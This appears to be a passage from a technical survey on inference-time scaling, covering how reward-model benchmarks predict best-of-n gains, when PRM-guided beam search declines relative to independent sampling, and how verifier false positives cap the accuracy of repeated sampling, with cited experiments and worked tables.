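In practice, benchmark scores predict gains fairly well. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' average scores on its benchmark with their best-of-n results on other tasks and found a correlation of 0.87, which leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Scores on the benchmark's factual accuracy section correlated most strongly with results on other tasks, and scores on its mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well. The average score was a weaker predictor for a test of following precise instructions and a test of factual recall.

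*RM-Bench* (2024) similarly found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark brought larger best-of-n gains on programming and mathematics problems, with a 13-billion-parameter model writing the answers. The researchers measured these gains against greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Their percentages are not comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, who used a random draw as the baseline.

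Such a correlation helps rank reward models, but it doesn't give a safe n for any of them. Even the top-ranked model could pick worse answers at the planned budget than at a smaller one. The tests may also use only small batches. *RMB* (2024), for example, checked its benchmark against best-of-n with five candidates per prompt, where rare high-scoring mistakes seldom turn up.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) records the highest point and the final value of each reward model's best-of-n curve, so a decline shows up as a gap between the two. Many of the reward models overoptimized on MBPP Plus, a set of Python programming problems.

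The same study measured how well reward models separate correct answers from wrong ones, using the area under the ROC curve, which is a in the formula above. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over five benchmarks, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored between 0.56 and 0.66, depending on which model wrote the answers. InternLM2-7B-Reward, about a fiftieth of the size, scored between 0.57 and 0.66. If a is 0.61 and half the answers are correct, a second draw raises accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points. Reward models that do well on pairs of very different answers can therefore still do poorly at picking the correct one from several attempts at the same problem.

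*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) treated as an open question whether accuracy on a fixed set of preferences predicts the results of optimizing against the reward model. *RewardBench 2* has since shown that a carefully built benchmark can predict average best-of-n results. Neither study shows that a benchmark score can predict where the peak will be.

### What separates the two kinds of case

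The most direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues, who changed the reward model but kept the candidates the same. In both sets of experiments, the choice of reward model often determined whether a large n helped or did harm. The reference model had less influence on the direction of the effect but strongly affected its size. With Llama-RM on GSM8K, for instance, accuracy rose by 58 percent for Mistral and by only 6 percent for Phi-3-Small.

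It is less clear what makes a reward model safe to use at large n. The ones that failed were mostly small or old, but they also differed from the others in training data and in how well they suited the task. The two smaller Skywork models declined on GSM8K, while the larger one from the same series reduced unsafe choices. Either size or the task might explain the difference, because no one ran all three on the same problems.

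In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose a way to tell when best-of-n is risky without knowing which answers are correct. They put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and look at how many answers come close to the maximum. In their model, the share of answers within a distance u of the maximum is u^(1/κ), where κ varies from prompt to prompt. With κ = 0.5, only 1 percent of answers score above 0.9, and with κ = 2, about 32 percent do. They call a distribution with a large κ heavy-tailed. They argue that best-of-n is risky for such distributions because many answers have high scores, where the reward model's errors may be large. When high scores are rare, they argue, it is better to strongly favor the highest-scoring answers.

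The shape of the score distribution may be a useful warning, but it cannot show whether the top answers are good. If a correct answer and a wrong one swapped scores at the top of the ranking, the distribution would be the same, yet best-of-n could select the wrong answer instead of the correct one. Someone still has to check the highest-scoring answers, and an ordinary benchmark includes very few of them. A test set of 1,000 random pairs contains about eight answers from the top 1/256 of scores, the region that best-of-256 mostly selects from.

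## Does step-by-step search reach the decline sooner than independent sampling?

Step-by-step search can decline sooner than independent sampling, but often it doesn't. In the most direct comparison, search got worse on easy mathematics questions as its budget grew from 4 to 256 solutions, while best-of-n with the same evaluator did not. On harder questions in the same experiment, search consistently did better than best-of-n. In several later experiments, search kept improving over the whole tested range. In some reported failures, search fell behind independent sampling but was still improving.

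### How beam search works

Best-of-n scores only finished answers. Step-by-step search also scores unfinished ones, so it can drop a bad start and continue from a better one. The evaluator is usually a process reward model, which scores a solution after each step. Some estimate the chance that the solution will end in the right answer, and others judge whether the latest step is correct.

The simplest common method is beam search. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, ran it with a budget N and a branching number M:

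1. Draw N first steps from the reference model.
2. Score each partial solution.
3. Keep the N/M partial solutions with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Draw M possible next steps for each one kept, which makes N partial solutions again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are finished, for at most 40 rounds, and choose among the results.

With N = 16 and M = 4, four partial solutions survive each round. With M = 1, the program discards nothing until the end, which is the same as best-of-n. With M = N, it keeps only one partial solution each round, which is greedy search.

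Each round of beam search generates N steps, so a full run produces about as much text as N independent solutions. Snell and colleagues therefore compared beam search at budget N with best-of-N. This comparison doesn't count the compute used by the evaluator, which beam search needs after every step.

### How pruning errors add up

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the reference model has a 10 percent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. A single solution is then correct 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9 percent of the time. Now suppose a greedy search draws 16 versions of each step and keeps the highest-scoring one, which halves the error rate to 5 percent. The search then succeeds 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9 percent of the time.

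Best-of-16 takes about as much compute as the search. If the 16 solutions are independent, at least one is correct with probability 1 − 0.651¹⁶, or 99.9 percent. Best-of-16 therefore beats the search if the evaluator picks a correct solution from the finished batch more than about 60 percent of the time. A single error in scoring an intermediate step can ruin the greedy search but doesn't affect best-of-16, which scores only finished solutions.

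| Chance of a fatal choice at each step | Search still on a correct path after ten steps |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% |
| 2% | 81.7% |
| 5% | 59.9% |
| 10% | 34.9% |

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, proved a general version of this result. They assume that the reward model's errors are a limited bias plus independent normal noise, and derive a minimum probability of failure at each step. The chance of surviving all the steps is at most the average product of the per-step survival chances. Keeping w partial solutions instead of one makes failure at each step rarer, because at least w bad ones must outscore every good one, but the survival chances still multiply across steps. The argument assumes that a lost path is never recovered, so a model that can correct its own mistakes would fail less often.

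Step-by-step search also makes its earliest choices using the least informative scores. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that the correlation between a process reward model's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since even a perfect estimate of the chance of success predicts the outcome less accurately when most of the solution is still unwritten.

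### Beam search against best-of-n

Snell and colleagues tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 questions from MATH. They first tried a process reward model trained on published human labels, but even best-of-n easily exploited it, probably because the labels were for GPT-4's solutions. They then trained another reward model on PaLM 2's own solutions. To label each step, they had PaLM 2 finish the solution 16 times from that point and counted how often it reached the right answer.

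At small budgets, beam search did much better than best-of-n. As the budget approached 256, its advantage shrank, and it often did worse than best-of-n. The researchers also tried lookahead search, which writes up to k further steps before scoring each partial solution. The extra steps should make the scores more accurate, but lookahead search generally did worst at equal budgets. This is partly because the extra steps count toward the budget, so with k = 3 a budget of 256 allows only 64 partial solutions at a time.

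The overall averages hid large differences between easy and hard questions. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, then tested budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

| Difficulty for the model | Beam search as the budget grew |
|---|---|
| Two easiest groups | Accuracy fell, while best-of-n showed no such sign |
| Next two groups | Consistently better than best-of-n |
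| Hardest group | Little progress with any method |

Their explanation is that the reward model judges most solutions to easy questions correctly, so further search mainly amplifies its mistakes. On harder questions, the reference model rarely finds a correct solution without guidance, so search can help more. Some of the solutions search found support the first half of this explanation. A few ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others were only one or two steps long.

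This is good evidence that search can reach the decline sooner, because both methods used the same models and budgets. However, both methods added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. This protects against a single overrated solution, so ordinary best-of-n, which returns the top-scoring solution, might have declined too. The protection is probably weaker in beam search, where many finished solutions start with the same steps and so may contain the same mistakes.

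Joo and Klabjan found a different pattern in their newer experiment, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model and a branching number of 4. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reference model | Task | Best-of-16 | Beam search, N = 16 | Best-of-64 | Beam search, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 87.3 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
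| Phi-3.5-mini | GSM8K | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 91.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 65.8 | 66.4 |

Beam search improved with the larger budget in all four rows, and in three of them it gained more than best-of-n did. It also improved on two sets of 30 competition problems, though these are too small for precise results. The extra budget helped search catch up with best-of-n here, whereas in the 2024 experiment it erased search's lead. Two budgets are not enough to locate a peak, and a decline could begin beyond 64.

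Cinquin and colleagues compared more kinds of search on 23 sets of math problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching process reward model. One method was Monte Carlo tree search, which finishes a solution from each new branch and uses the final scores to decide where to branch next.

| Method | Average accuracy | Text generated (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
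| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, 4 kept, 6 candidates each | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

The differences between best-of-8 and the last two methods are not statistically significant, so search did about as well as independent sampling but used much more compute. The two rows for greedy search come closest to showing the effect of a larger budget. More than tripling the number of candidates didn't help, but a change of 0.4 points is too small to count as a decline.

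### Falling behind while still improving

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found much larger gaps, but they counted a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions was correct (pass@k). Their results therefore show how often search loses every correct solution, not how often a program would return a wrong one.

They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH, with two kinds of evaluator. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, and a process reward model judges the steps. The table shows how many percentage points search was ahead of or behind independent sampling for DeepSeekMath on MATH, whose problems range from level 1 (easiest) to level 5.

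| Level | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Independent sampling overtook search at 4 solutions on MATH with the outcome value model, and by 16 solutions on GSM8K with the process reward model. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of solutions favors search, which drew eight candidates per step for each solution it finished and so generated roughly eight times as much text.

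But pass@k for search was still rising in these tests, only more slowly than for independent sampling. The signs of overoptimization were clearer when the researchers kept eight partial solutions per round but had the evaluator choose them from more and more candidates. Pass@8 then stopped improving and in some cases fell.

Yu, Li and Wang also traced the problems that search failed to solve. A generation failure occurs when, at some step, none of the reference model's partial solutions could still lead to the right answer. In a selection failure, at least one could, but the evaluator ranked all such solutions too low and the program discarded them. Selection failures made up 77 to 89 percent of the total, depending on the model and task. They involve both ranking and pruning errors, since the bad ranking causes the bad pruning.

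These percentages don't show that the evaluator was worse than chance. The search kept 8 of 64 candidates per round. If only 3 could still lead to the right answer, choosing 8 at random would discard all 3 of them 67 percent of the time. The researchers found that selection failures were most common when such candidates were rare.

### Wider beams with better and worse scores

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compares two evaluators under the same search method. At beam width k, the search kept k partial solutions and drew k continuations of each. One version used a process reward model, and the other used perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it. The test covered 5,975 questions in ten subjects.

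| Reference model | Perplexity, k = 1 | Perplexity, k = 4 | Process reward model, k = 1 | Process reward model, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Wider search helped all three models when guided by the process reward model, but none when guided by perplexity. The two declines are uncertain, because each is no more than about 1.5 times its standard error. The tests stopped at 16 candidates per step, because one subject at k = 4 took about a week on one processor.

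Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates. Let Δ be the average lead in score of a correct candidate over a wrong one, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The best of n − 1 wrong candidates gets a lucky bonus of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

If Δ is 2.33 times σ, the limit is about 16 candidates. If the two are equal, it is between 2 and 3.

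The formula assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many the program draws. In practice, a larger pool usually contains more correct candidates. If their share stays the same, noise drawn from the same normal distribution for every candidate can limit the gain from wider search, as it does in best-of-n, but it doesn't explain a fall below the accuracy of a single draw. If the declines under perplexity scoring are real, perplexity scoring probably ranked wrong steps above correct ones, for instance because the wrong steps were fluent and predictable.

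Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in larger models. They tested eight open models, including one with 235 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Their beam search kept the text to which the model assigned the highest probability, and accuracy stayed flat or fell as the beam widened. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply beyond a width of 2. The search used no reward model, so this is evidence against guiding search by a model's own confidence, but not against guiding it with a trained evaluator.

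Search also improved with larger budgets outside mathematics. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model scored partial answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100, and beam search improved in every setting as the number of continuations per step grew from 4 to 20. With one of the models, though, beam search did worse on science questions than writing a single answer, especially at the smaller budgets.

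### Harder selection or fewer different attempts?

Search can do worse than independent sampling even if it doesn't exploit the evaluator's errors. Suppose the program kept 4 of 16 partial solutions at random in each round. The finished solutions would be as good on average as independent ones, but after a few rounds most would share the same first steps. With fewer different attempts, the batch would contain a correct solution less often. Some of the gap that Yu, Li and Wang measured must come from this loss of diversity.

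Other results are harder to explain without errors in the scores. Snell and colleagues saw solutions padded with empty steps on some questions, which loss of diversity alone would not produce. Loss of diversity also doesn't explain why the same beam search helped with one evaluator but not another in Dalal and colleagues' experiment.

Joo and Klabjan provide separate evidence that diversity matters. They changed only the rule for choosing which partial solutions to keep, subtracting a penalty when the chosen ones were too similar. With N = 64, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 76.6 to 78.8 percent for Qwen and from 66.4 to 70.2 percent for Phi. This doesn't completely isolate the effect of diversity, because similar solutions also tend to receive similar scoring errors, and the penalty limits how many of them the search keeps.

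*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a related problem in particle filtering, which randomly selects partial solutions to keep, favoring those that score higher. When the reward model is imperfect, the method can commit too early to a few paths. A version designed to preserve diversity did better at every budget tested.

In the worst case, preventing early pruning requires an impractically wide beam. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a problem with answers of H tokens in which the wrong starts look better than the right ones until halfway through. Beam search discards every right start unless it keeps more than 2^(H/2 − 1) partial answers, which is more than 500,000 for a 40-token answer.

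## How do a verifier's false positives cap the accuracy of repeated sampling?

If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, the accuracy of retrying until an answer passes can't exceed the fraction of accepted answers that are correct. This limit can be very low on hard problems, because the model writes far more wrong answers than right ones.

Because a verifier judges each answer separately instead of ranking candidates, as best-of-n and beam search do, the ceiling is easy to calculate.

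### The ceiling

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The verifier passes correct answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- The answer is right and passes, with probability pt.
- The answer is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The verifier rejects the answer, and the program tries again.

After a rejection, the next attempt has exactly the same chances. Right and wrong answers therefore pass in the same proportion at every attempt, and the accepted answer is right with probability

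pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. It takes 1/(pt + (1 − p)f) attempts on average to get a pass.

Suppose a verifier passes every correct answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem 20 percent of the time, the accepted answer is right 83 percent of the time and takes about 4 attempts to find. On a harder problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time, the accepted answer is right only 17 percent of the time and takes about 17 attempts. The table shows how results on the harder problem change as the limit on attempts rises.

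| Attempts allowed | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 94.1% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 18.1% | 78.2% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 11.9% | 58.8% | 29.3% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 16.8% | 83.0% | 0.2% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 16.8% | 83.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

With 4 attempts, the program finds a right answer almost as often as a perfect chooser would, but with 1,000 attempts it does so only about a sixth as often as a perfect chooser. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved that a false-positive rate of f reduces accuracy by at most n·f over n samples. If f is 0.1 percent, the loss at n = 10 is at most one percentage point, so an experiment with so few samples may not reveal the ceiling.

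The same paper shows that generating all n answers and returning a random one of those that pass gives the same accuracy as stopping at the first pass, so generating more answers after one has passed doesn't improve accuracy.

The formula is easier to use with odds. Passing the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 20 in this example. Odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99, or 17 percent. To reach 90 percent on the harder problem, t/f would have to be 891, so the verifier could pass only about one in 900 wrong answers.

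Rejecting correct answers also lowers the ceiling, unless f is zero. If f is 5 percent and t falls from 100 to 50 percent, the ceiling on the easier problem falls from 83 to 71 percent.

### Why late passes are less reliable

For a single problem, a pass on the twentieth attempt is as reliable as one on the first, but across a set of problems it is less reliable, because the easy problems tend to get a passing answer early and need no more attempts. Suppose half the problems are like the easier one above and half like the harder one. Of the answers that pass on the first attempt, 70 percent are right. By the twentieth attempt, most of the remaining problems are hard, and only 21 percent of the answers that pass on that attempt are right.

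If the program keeps sampling until every problem has an answer that passes, its overall accuracy is the average of the two ceilings, 50 percent. Someone who measured accuracy only on answers that passed on the first attempt would expect 70 percent.

### How benchmarks can hide the ceiling

Much of the enthusiasm for repeated sampling came from Brown and colleagues, who found that pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k samples, kept growing over thousands of samples even where majority voting and a reward model had leveled off. They expected programming to be different because unit tests could pick out the correct answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9 percent of issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt.

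A fix counted as correct if it passed the repository's unit tests. Because the same tests served as both the verifier and the measure of correctness, a wrong fix that passed would have counted as a success. In such an experiment, false positives can't lower the ceiling on measured accuracy below 100 percent.

Brown and colleagues reported problems with the tests. For 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code, so a fix could pass by chance. The results were similar without these issues. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, they ran the tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and at least one solution failed for 35 of the 122 problems they checked. Most of the errors they documented were therefore rejections of correct code, which lower t instead of raising f.

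The largest relative gains also came from problems that the model almost never solves, where false positives reduce accuracy the most. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, pass@k on CodeContests rose from 0.02 percent with one sample to 7.1 percent with 10,000. If a model solves a problem 0.02 percent of the time and one in 1,000 wrong programs passes the tests, only about 17 percent of passing programs are correct.

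### Weaker models and incomplete tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. They used the few tests that come with each task as the verifier, and the stricter HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same tasks, as the answer key. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false positive.

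They used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+. The models ranged from small open ones such as Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o. After they removed tasks with faulty or inconsistent tests, 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 321 MBPP+ tasks remained.

Across several model families, models with higher single-sample accuracy on the extended tests also had a larger share of correct programs among those that passed the original tests. The relationship was nearly linear. That share is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited attempts. Weaker models solved fewer tasks, and a larger share of their programs that passed the original tests was wrong.

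If a strong model is correct 85 percent of the time on its first try, and only 80 percent of the programs a weak model gets past the verifier are correct, the weak model can't catch up by retrying. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

That ranking covers models from 2024 or earlier, and today's models are far stronger. But the argument applies to any pair of models and any verifier that accepts some wrong answers.

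Incomplete tests on some tasks caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90 percent of the passing programs were correct, and the link between accuracy and false positives was stronger on these tasks. Better tests would therefore raise the ceiling. The study used tests written by people and did not test what happens when a language model writes them, as would often be necessary in practice.

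Some weak models never produced a passing program for some tasks, so nobody knows how reliable a pass on those tasks would be. Cohere's Command Light, for example, had no passing program for a substantial share of HumanEval+ tasks even after 1,000 attempts at each.

The extended tests can also be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues argue that if these tests miss errors, the true gap is even larger. But tests that are too strict would make the gap look larger than it is. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find all words of at least four characters in a string. A GPT-3.5 program splits the string at spaces, so it returns "long." with the period, while the extended test expects "long". Stroebl and colleagues count this as a false positive, though many people would accept the program.

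### How many attempts are worthwhile?

When a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, an extra attempt can't hurt and may turn a failure into a success. In practice, a wrong answer is often worse, because a hidden bug can do damage after someone installs the software.

Let a right answer be worth 1, no answer 0, and a wrong answer −c. Another attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of getting a right answer that passes the verifier is more than c times the chance of getting a wrong one that passes. This means that more than c/(1 + c) of the answers that pass at that attempt must be right. That share falls as the easy problems drop out, so the program should eventually stop sampling.

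Stroebl and colleagues built a small model of this process using numbers measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58 percent of the tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Llama solves the easy tasks 87 percent of the time and the hard ones 13 percent. The tests pass every correct program and 25 percent of wrong ones.

| Attempt | Tasks still without a pass before it | Share of new passes that are right |
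|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | 38% |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the share of right answers must exceed 50 percent, so the program should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, the share must exceed 67 percent, and one attempt is best. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the share must exceed 91 percent, and it is better not to use the model at all.

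They also measured the best limit on attempts directly. They drew up to 200 programs per HumanEval task in 1,000 random orders, stopped at the first one that passed, and averaged the rewards. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. For some models, it was zero when the penalty was higher.

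For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong passes grew much more slowly with the number of attempts, and the best limit on attempts was much higher, especially when wrong answers did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for this difference. The results also depend on c, which the study does not estimate for any real use.

The calculation also assumes the program treats every task the same. A program that could detect the hard tasks would skip them and keep trying on the easy ones, where 96 percent of passes are right in the example above.

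### What the wrong programs look like

Stroebl and colleagues examined ten false positives by hand. Some contained errors in logic that the original tests missed. For example, one program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. Other programs failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, or were too slow for large inputs.

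False positives were also less readable. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the models to follow a naming convention (camelCase or snake_case), keep lines and functions short, or comment each line. Programs that passed only the original tests followed these instructions less often than correct programs, for every model and measure. Retrying with weak tests can therefore lower code quality in ways that no test measures. A difficult task could lead to both untidy code and errors, so this result doesn't show that one causes the other.

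The result may be useful in practice, because a program can check naming and line length. Stroebl and colleagues did not test whether such a check would remove enough false positives to raise the accuracy ceiling.

### Strong models' wrong answers pass more often

Stroebl and colleagues define the "false positive rate" as the share of passing answers that are wrong, while Iyengar defines it as f, the share of wrong answers that pass. The two rates move in opposite directions on these benchmarks.

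Iyengar reanalyzed the HumanEval and MBPP programs released by Stroebl and colleagues. Among 17 models on HumanEval, f rose with single-sample accuracy, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna 7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. The rank correlation was 0.97, and it was 0.95 among ten models on MBPP. For CodeContests, Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against the tests visible to contestants and against the full set. The three models there ranked in the same order by f as by accuracy.

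Stroebl and colleagues found that a smaller share of passing programs are wrong when the model is strong. Iyengar reports that a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs pass, and presents this as a replication of the earlier correlation, but it is a separate finding because it measures a different rate. The likely reason for Iyengar's result is that a weak model's wrong programs are often badly broken, while a strong model's usually work except in rare cases that a short list of tests misses.

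The ceiling formula shows how both can be true. Suppose the weaker model succeeds on 10 percent of its attempts and the stronger one on 90 percent, and every correct program passes the tests.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, p | 10% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that pass, f | 1.5% | 31% |
| Passing answers that are right | 88% | 97% |

The stronger model's wrong programs pass the verifier about 20 times as often as the weaker model's, but it writes so few of them that its accuracy ceiling is still higher. Stroebl and colleagues had speculated that weaker models produce more false positives because they understand the tasks less well. The table suggests a simpler explanation, that weaker models write many more wrong programs.

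The pattern also means that a value of f measured on one model can't be reused for a new one. Tests that seemed strict for an older model may let through a third of a newer model's mistakes. On problems that the newer model rarely solves, its accuracy ceiling could even be lower than the older model's.

Iyengar extended the analysis to evaluators that give scores, using 19 reward models on MATH-500. With a fixed pass mark, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one for 16 of the 19 reward models. Iyengar then set a separate pass mark for each language model, so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed. The pattern disappeared, with the larger model's wrong answers passing more often for only 9 of the 19. The reward models had given all the larger model's answers higher scores, and moving the pass mark corrected for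 that. The same correction isn't possible with unit tests, because they have no pass mark to adjust.

Language models acting as judges can have a much higher false positive rate than unit tests. In the same study, a judge picked at random from a group of eight accepted 93 percent of correct MATH-500 answers but also 51 percent of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by less than two. The accuracy ceiling averaged about 72 percent across the problems, and a majority vote over nine judge calls did not raise it.

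An average value of f can also be misleading, because f varies widely between problems. For most CodeContests problems, no wrong program in the sample passed the visible tests, but for a few problems many did. Unlimited retrying is safe on the problems where none passed, but useless on some of the others.

### Stricter pass marks and the ROC curve

If a verifier gives scores, raising the pass mark lowers both t and f. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out how high the accuracy ceiling can go, mainly using the ROC curve, which plots t against f for every possible pass mark. The curve runs from a pass mark that accepts everything, where both rates are 1, to one that accepts almost nothing, where both are close to 0.

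The ratio t/f is the slope of a straight line from the origin to a point on the curve. A stricter pass mark moves the point toward the origin. In the limit, t/f becomes the slope of the curve itself at the origin. Calling that slope m, the highest accuracy that ever stricter pass marks lead to is

mp / (mp + 1 − p).

If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100 percent. Dorner and colleagues proved that, as n grows, best-of-n approaches the same limit, so ranking answers instead of accepting or rejecting them does not avoid the ceiling. They also proved that when answers are either right or wrong, the accuracy of best-of-n can fall only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that it bends upward somewhere.

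Results with a few samples depend on the other end of the ROC curve, where the verifier rejects only the worst answers. Two verifiers can therefore perform identically with a few samples but very differently with many. In an invented example, the model is right 20 percent of the time, and verifiers A and B have the same ROC curve from the loosest pass mark to the medium one.

| Pass mark | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Average attempts | Accuracy |
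|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Medium, A or B | 80% | 20% | 3.1 | 50% |
| Strict, A | 8% | 2% | 31 | 50% |
| Strict, B | 50% | 1% | 9.3 | 93% |

Verifiers A and B have indistinguishable accuracy up to about three attempts. After that, A's accuracy never improves, however strict the pass mark, while B's reaches 93 percent with nine attempts.

Dorner and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Any accuracy measurements up to a given budget are consistent with accuracy going to either 0 or 100 percent as the budget grows, depending on the verifier. If the accuracy curve is known to be concave, accuracy can't fall, but it may still stop improving immediately or rise to 100 percent.

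Their experiments used Qwen3 and Llama models to answer questions from GSM8K and MATH-500 and to score the answers from 0 to 10. For a small set of questions, they drew 1,000 answers per question, estimated the ROC curve, and used it to predict accuracy. The predictions closely matched the results. On the full GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few samples, but their results clearly differed with more samples.

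They also found that retrying until an answer passes beats best-of-n for the same average number of draws, provided that the curve is concave. For example, a pass mark that accepts one answer in ten takes ten draws on average and always returns an answer from the top tenth of scores. Best-of-10 does so only 65 percent of the time, because some batches contain no answer that good. The advantage disappears as the budget grows. Retrying also has practical drawbacks, since the number of draws is unpredictable and they are hard to run in parallel.

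A strict pass mark is useful only if the program has enough compute to make extra attempts. Iyengar tested a language model that scored an agent's attempts to fix software issues. With one attempt per issue, the agent solved 32.5 percent. Keeping only attempts that scored above 0.5 lowered this to 25.1 percent, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them.

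Labeled data can help predict the accuracy of repeated sampling better than a simple extrapolation does. Iyengar estimated problem difficulty and the verifier's error rates from a small number of labeled answers per problem, then used the ceiling formula to predict accuracy for up to 8,192 samples. With a simulated verifier, these predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the early results, which kept predicting gains after accuracy had leveled off. With real CodeContests tests, the difference was small, 2.1 points against 2.8. For selecting the highest-scoring software fix, the power law was more accurate, with an error of 1.6 points against 3.3. That selection depends on the highest scores, and a small sample contains little information about them.

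### Can a larger pool make verification easier?

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each question and then check them. To check a solution, the model rewrote the argument as a formal proof, looked for errors, and decided whether the answer was correct. It did this up to 50 times per solution, and the solution's score was the share of checks that judged it correct. The program returned the solution with the highest score. If the top three had nearly equal scores but gave different answers, the model compared them in pairs.

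| Test | One answer | Majority vote of 200 | Self-verification of 200 | Pass@200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 questions) | 85.2% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 99.0% |
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 6.7% | 26.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| LiveBench Math (200 questions) | 52.0% | 59.0% | 67.5% | 82.0% |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140 questions) | 45.0% | 53.6% | 69.3% | 97.9% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and one AIME question is worth 6.7 points. Self-verification beat majority voting on all four tests, but on MATH it needed the pairwise comparisons to do so. Without them, it solved 457 questions, compared with 460 for majority voting.

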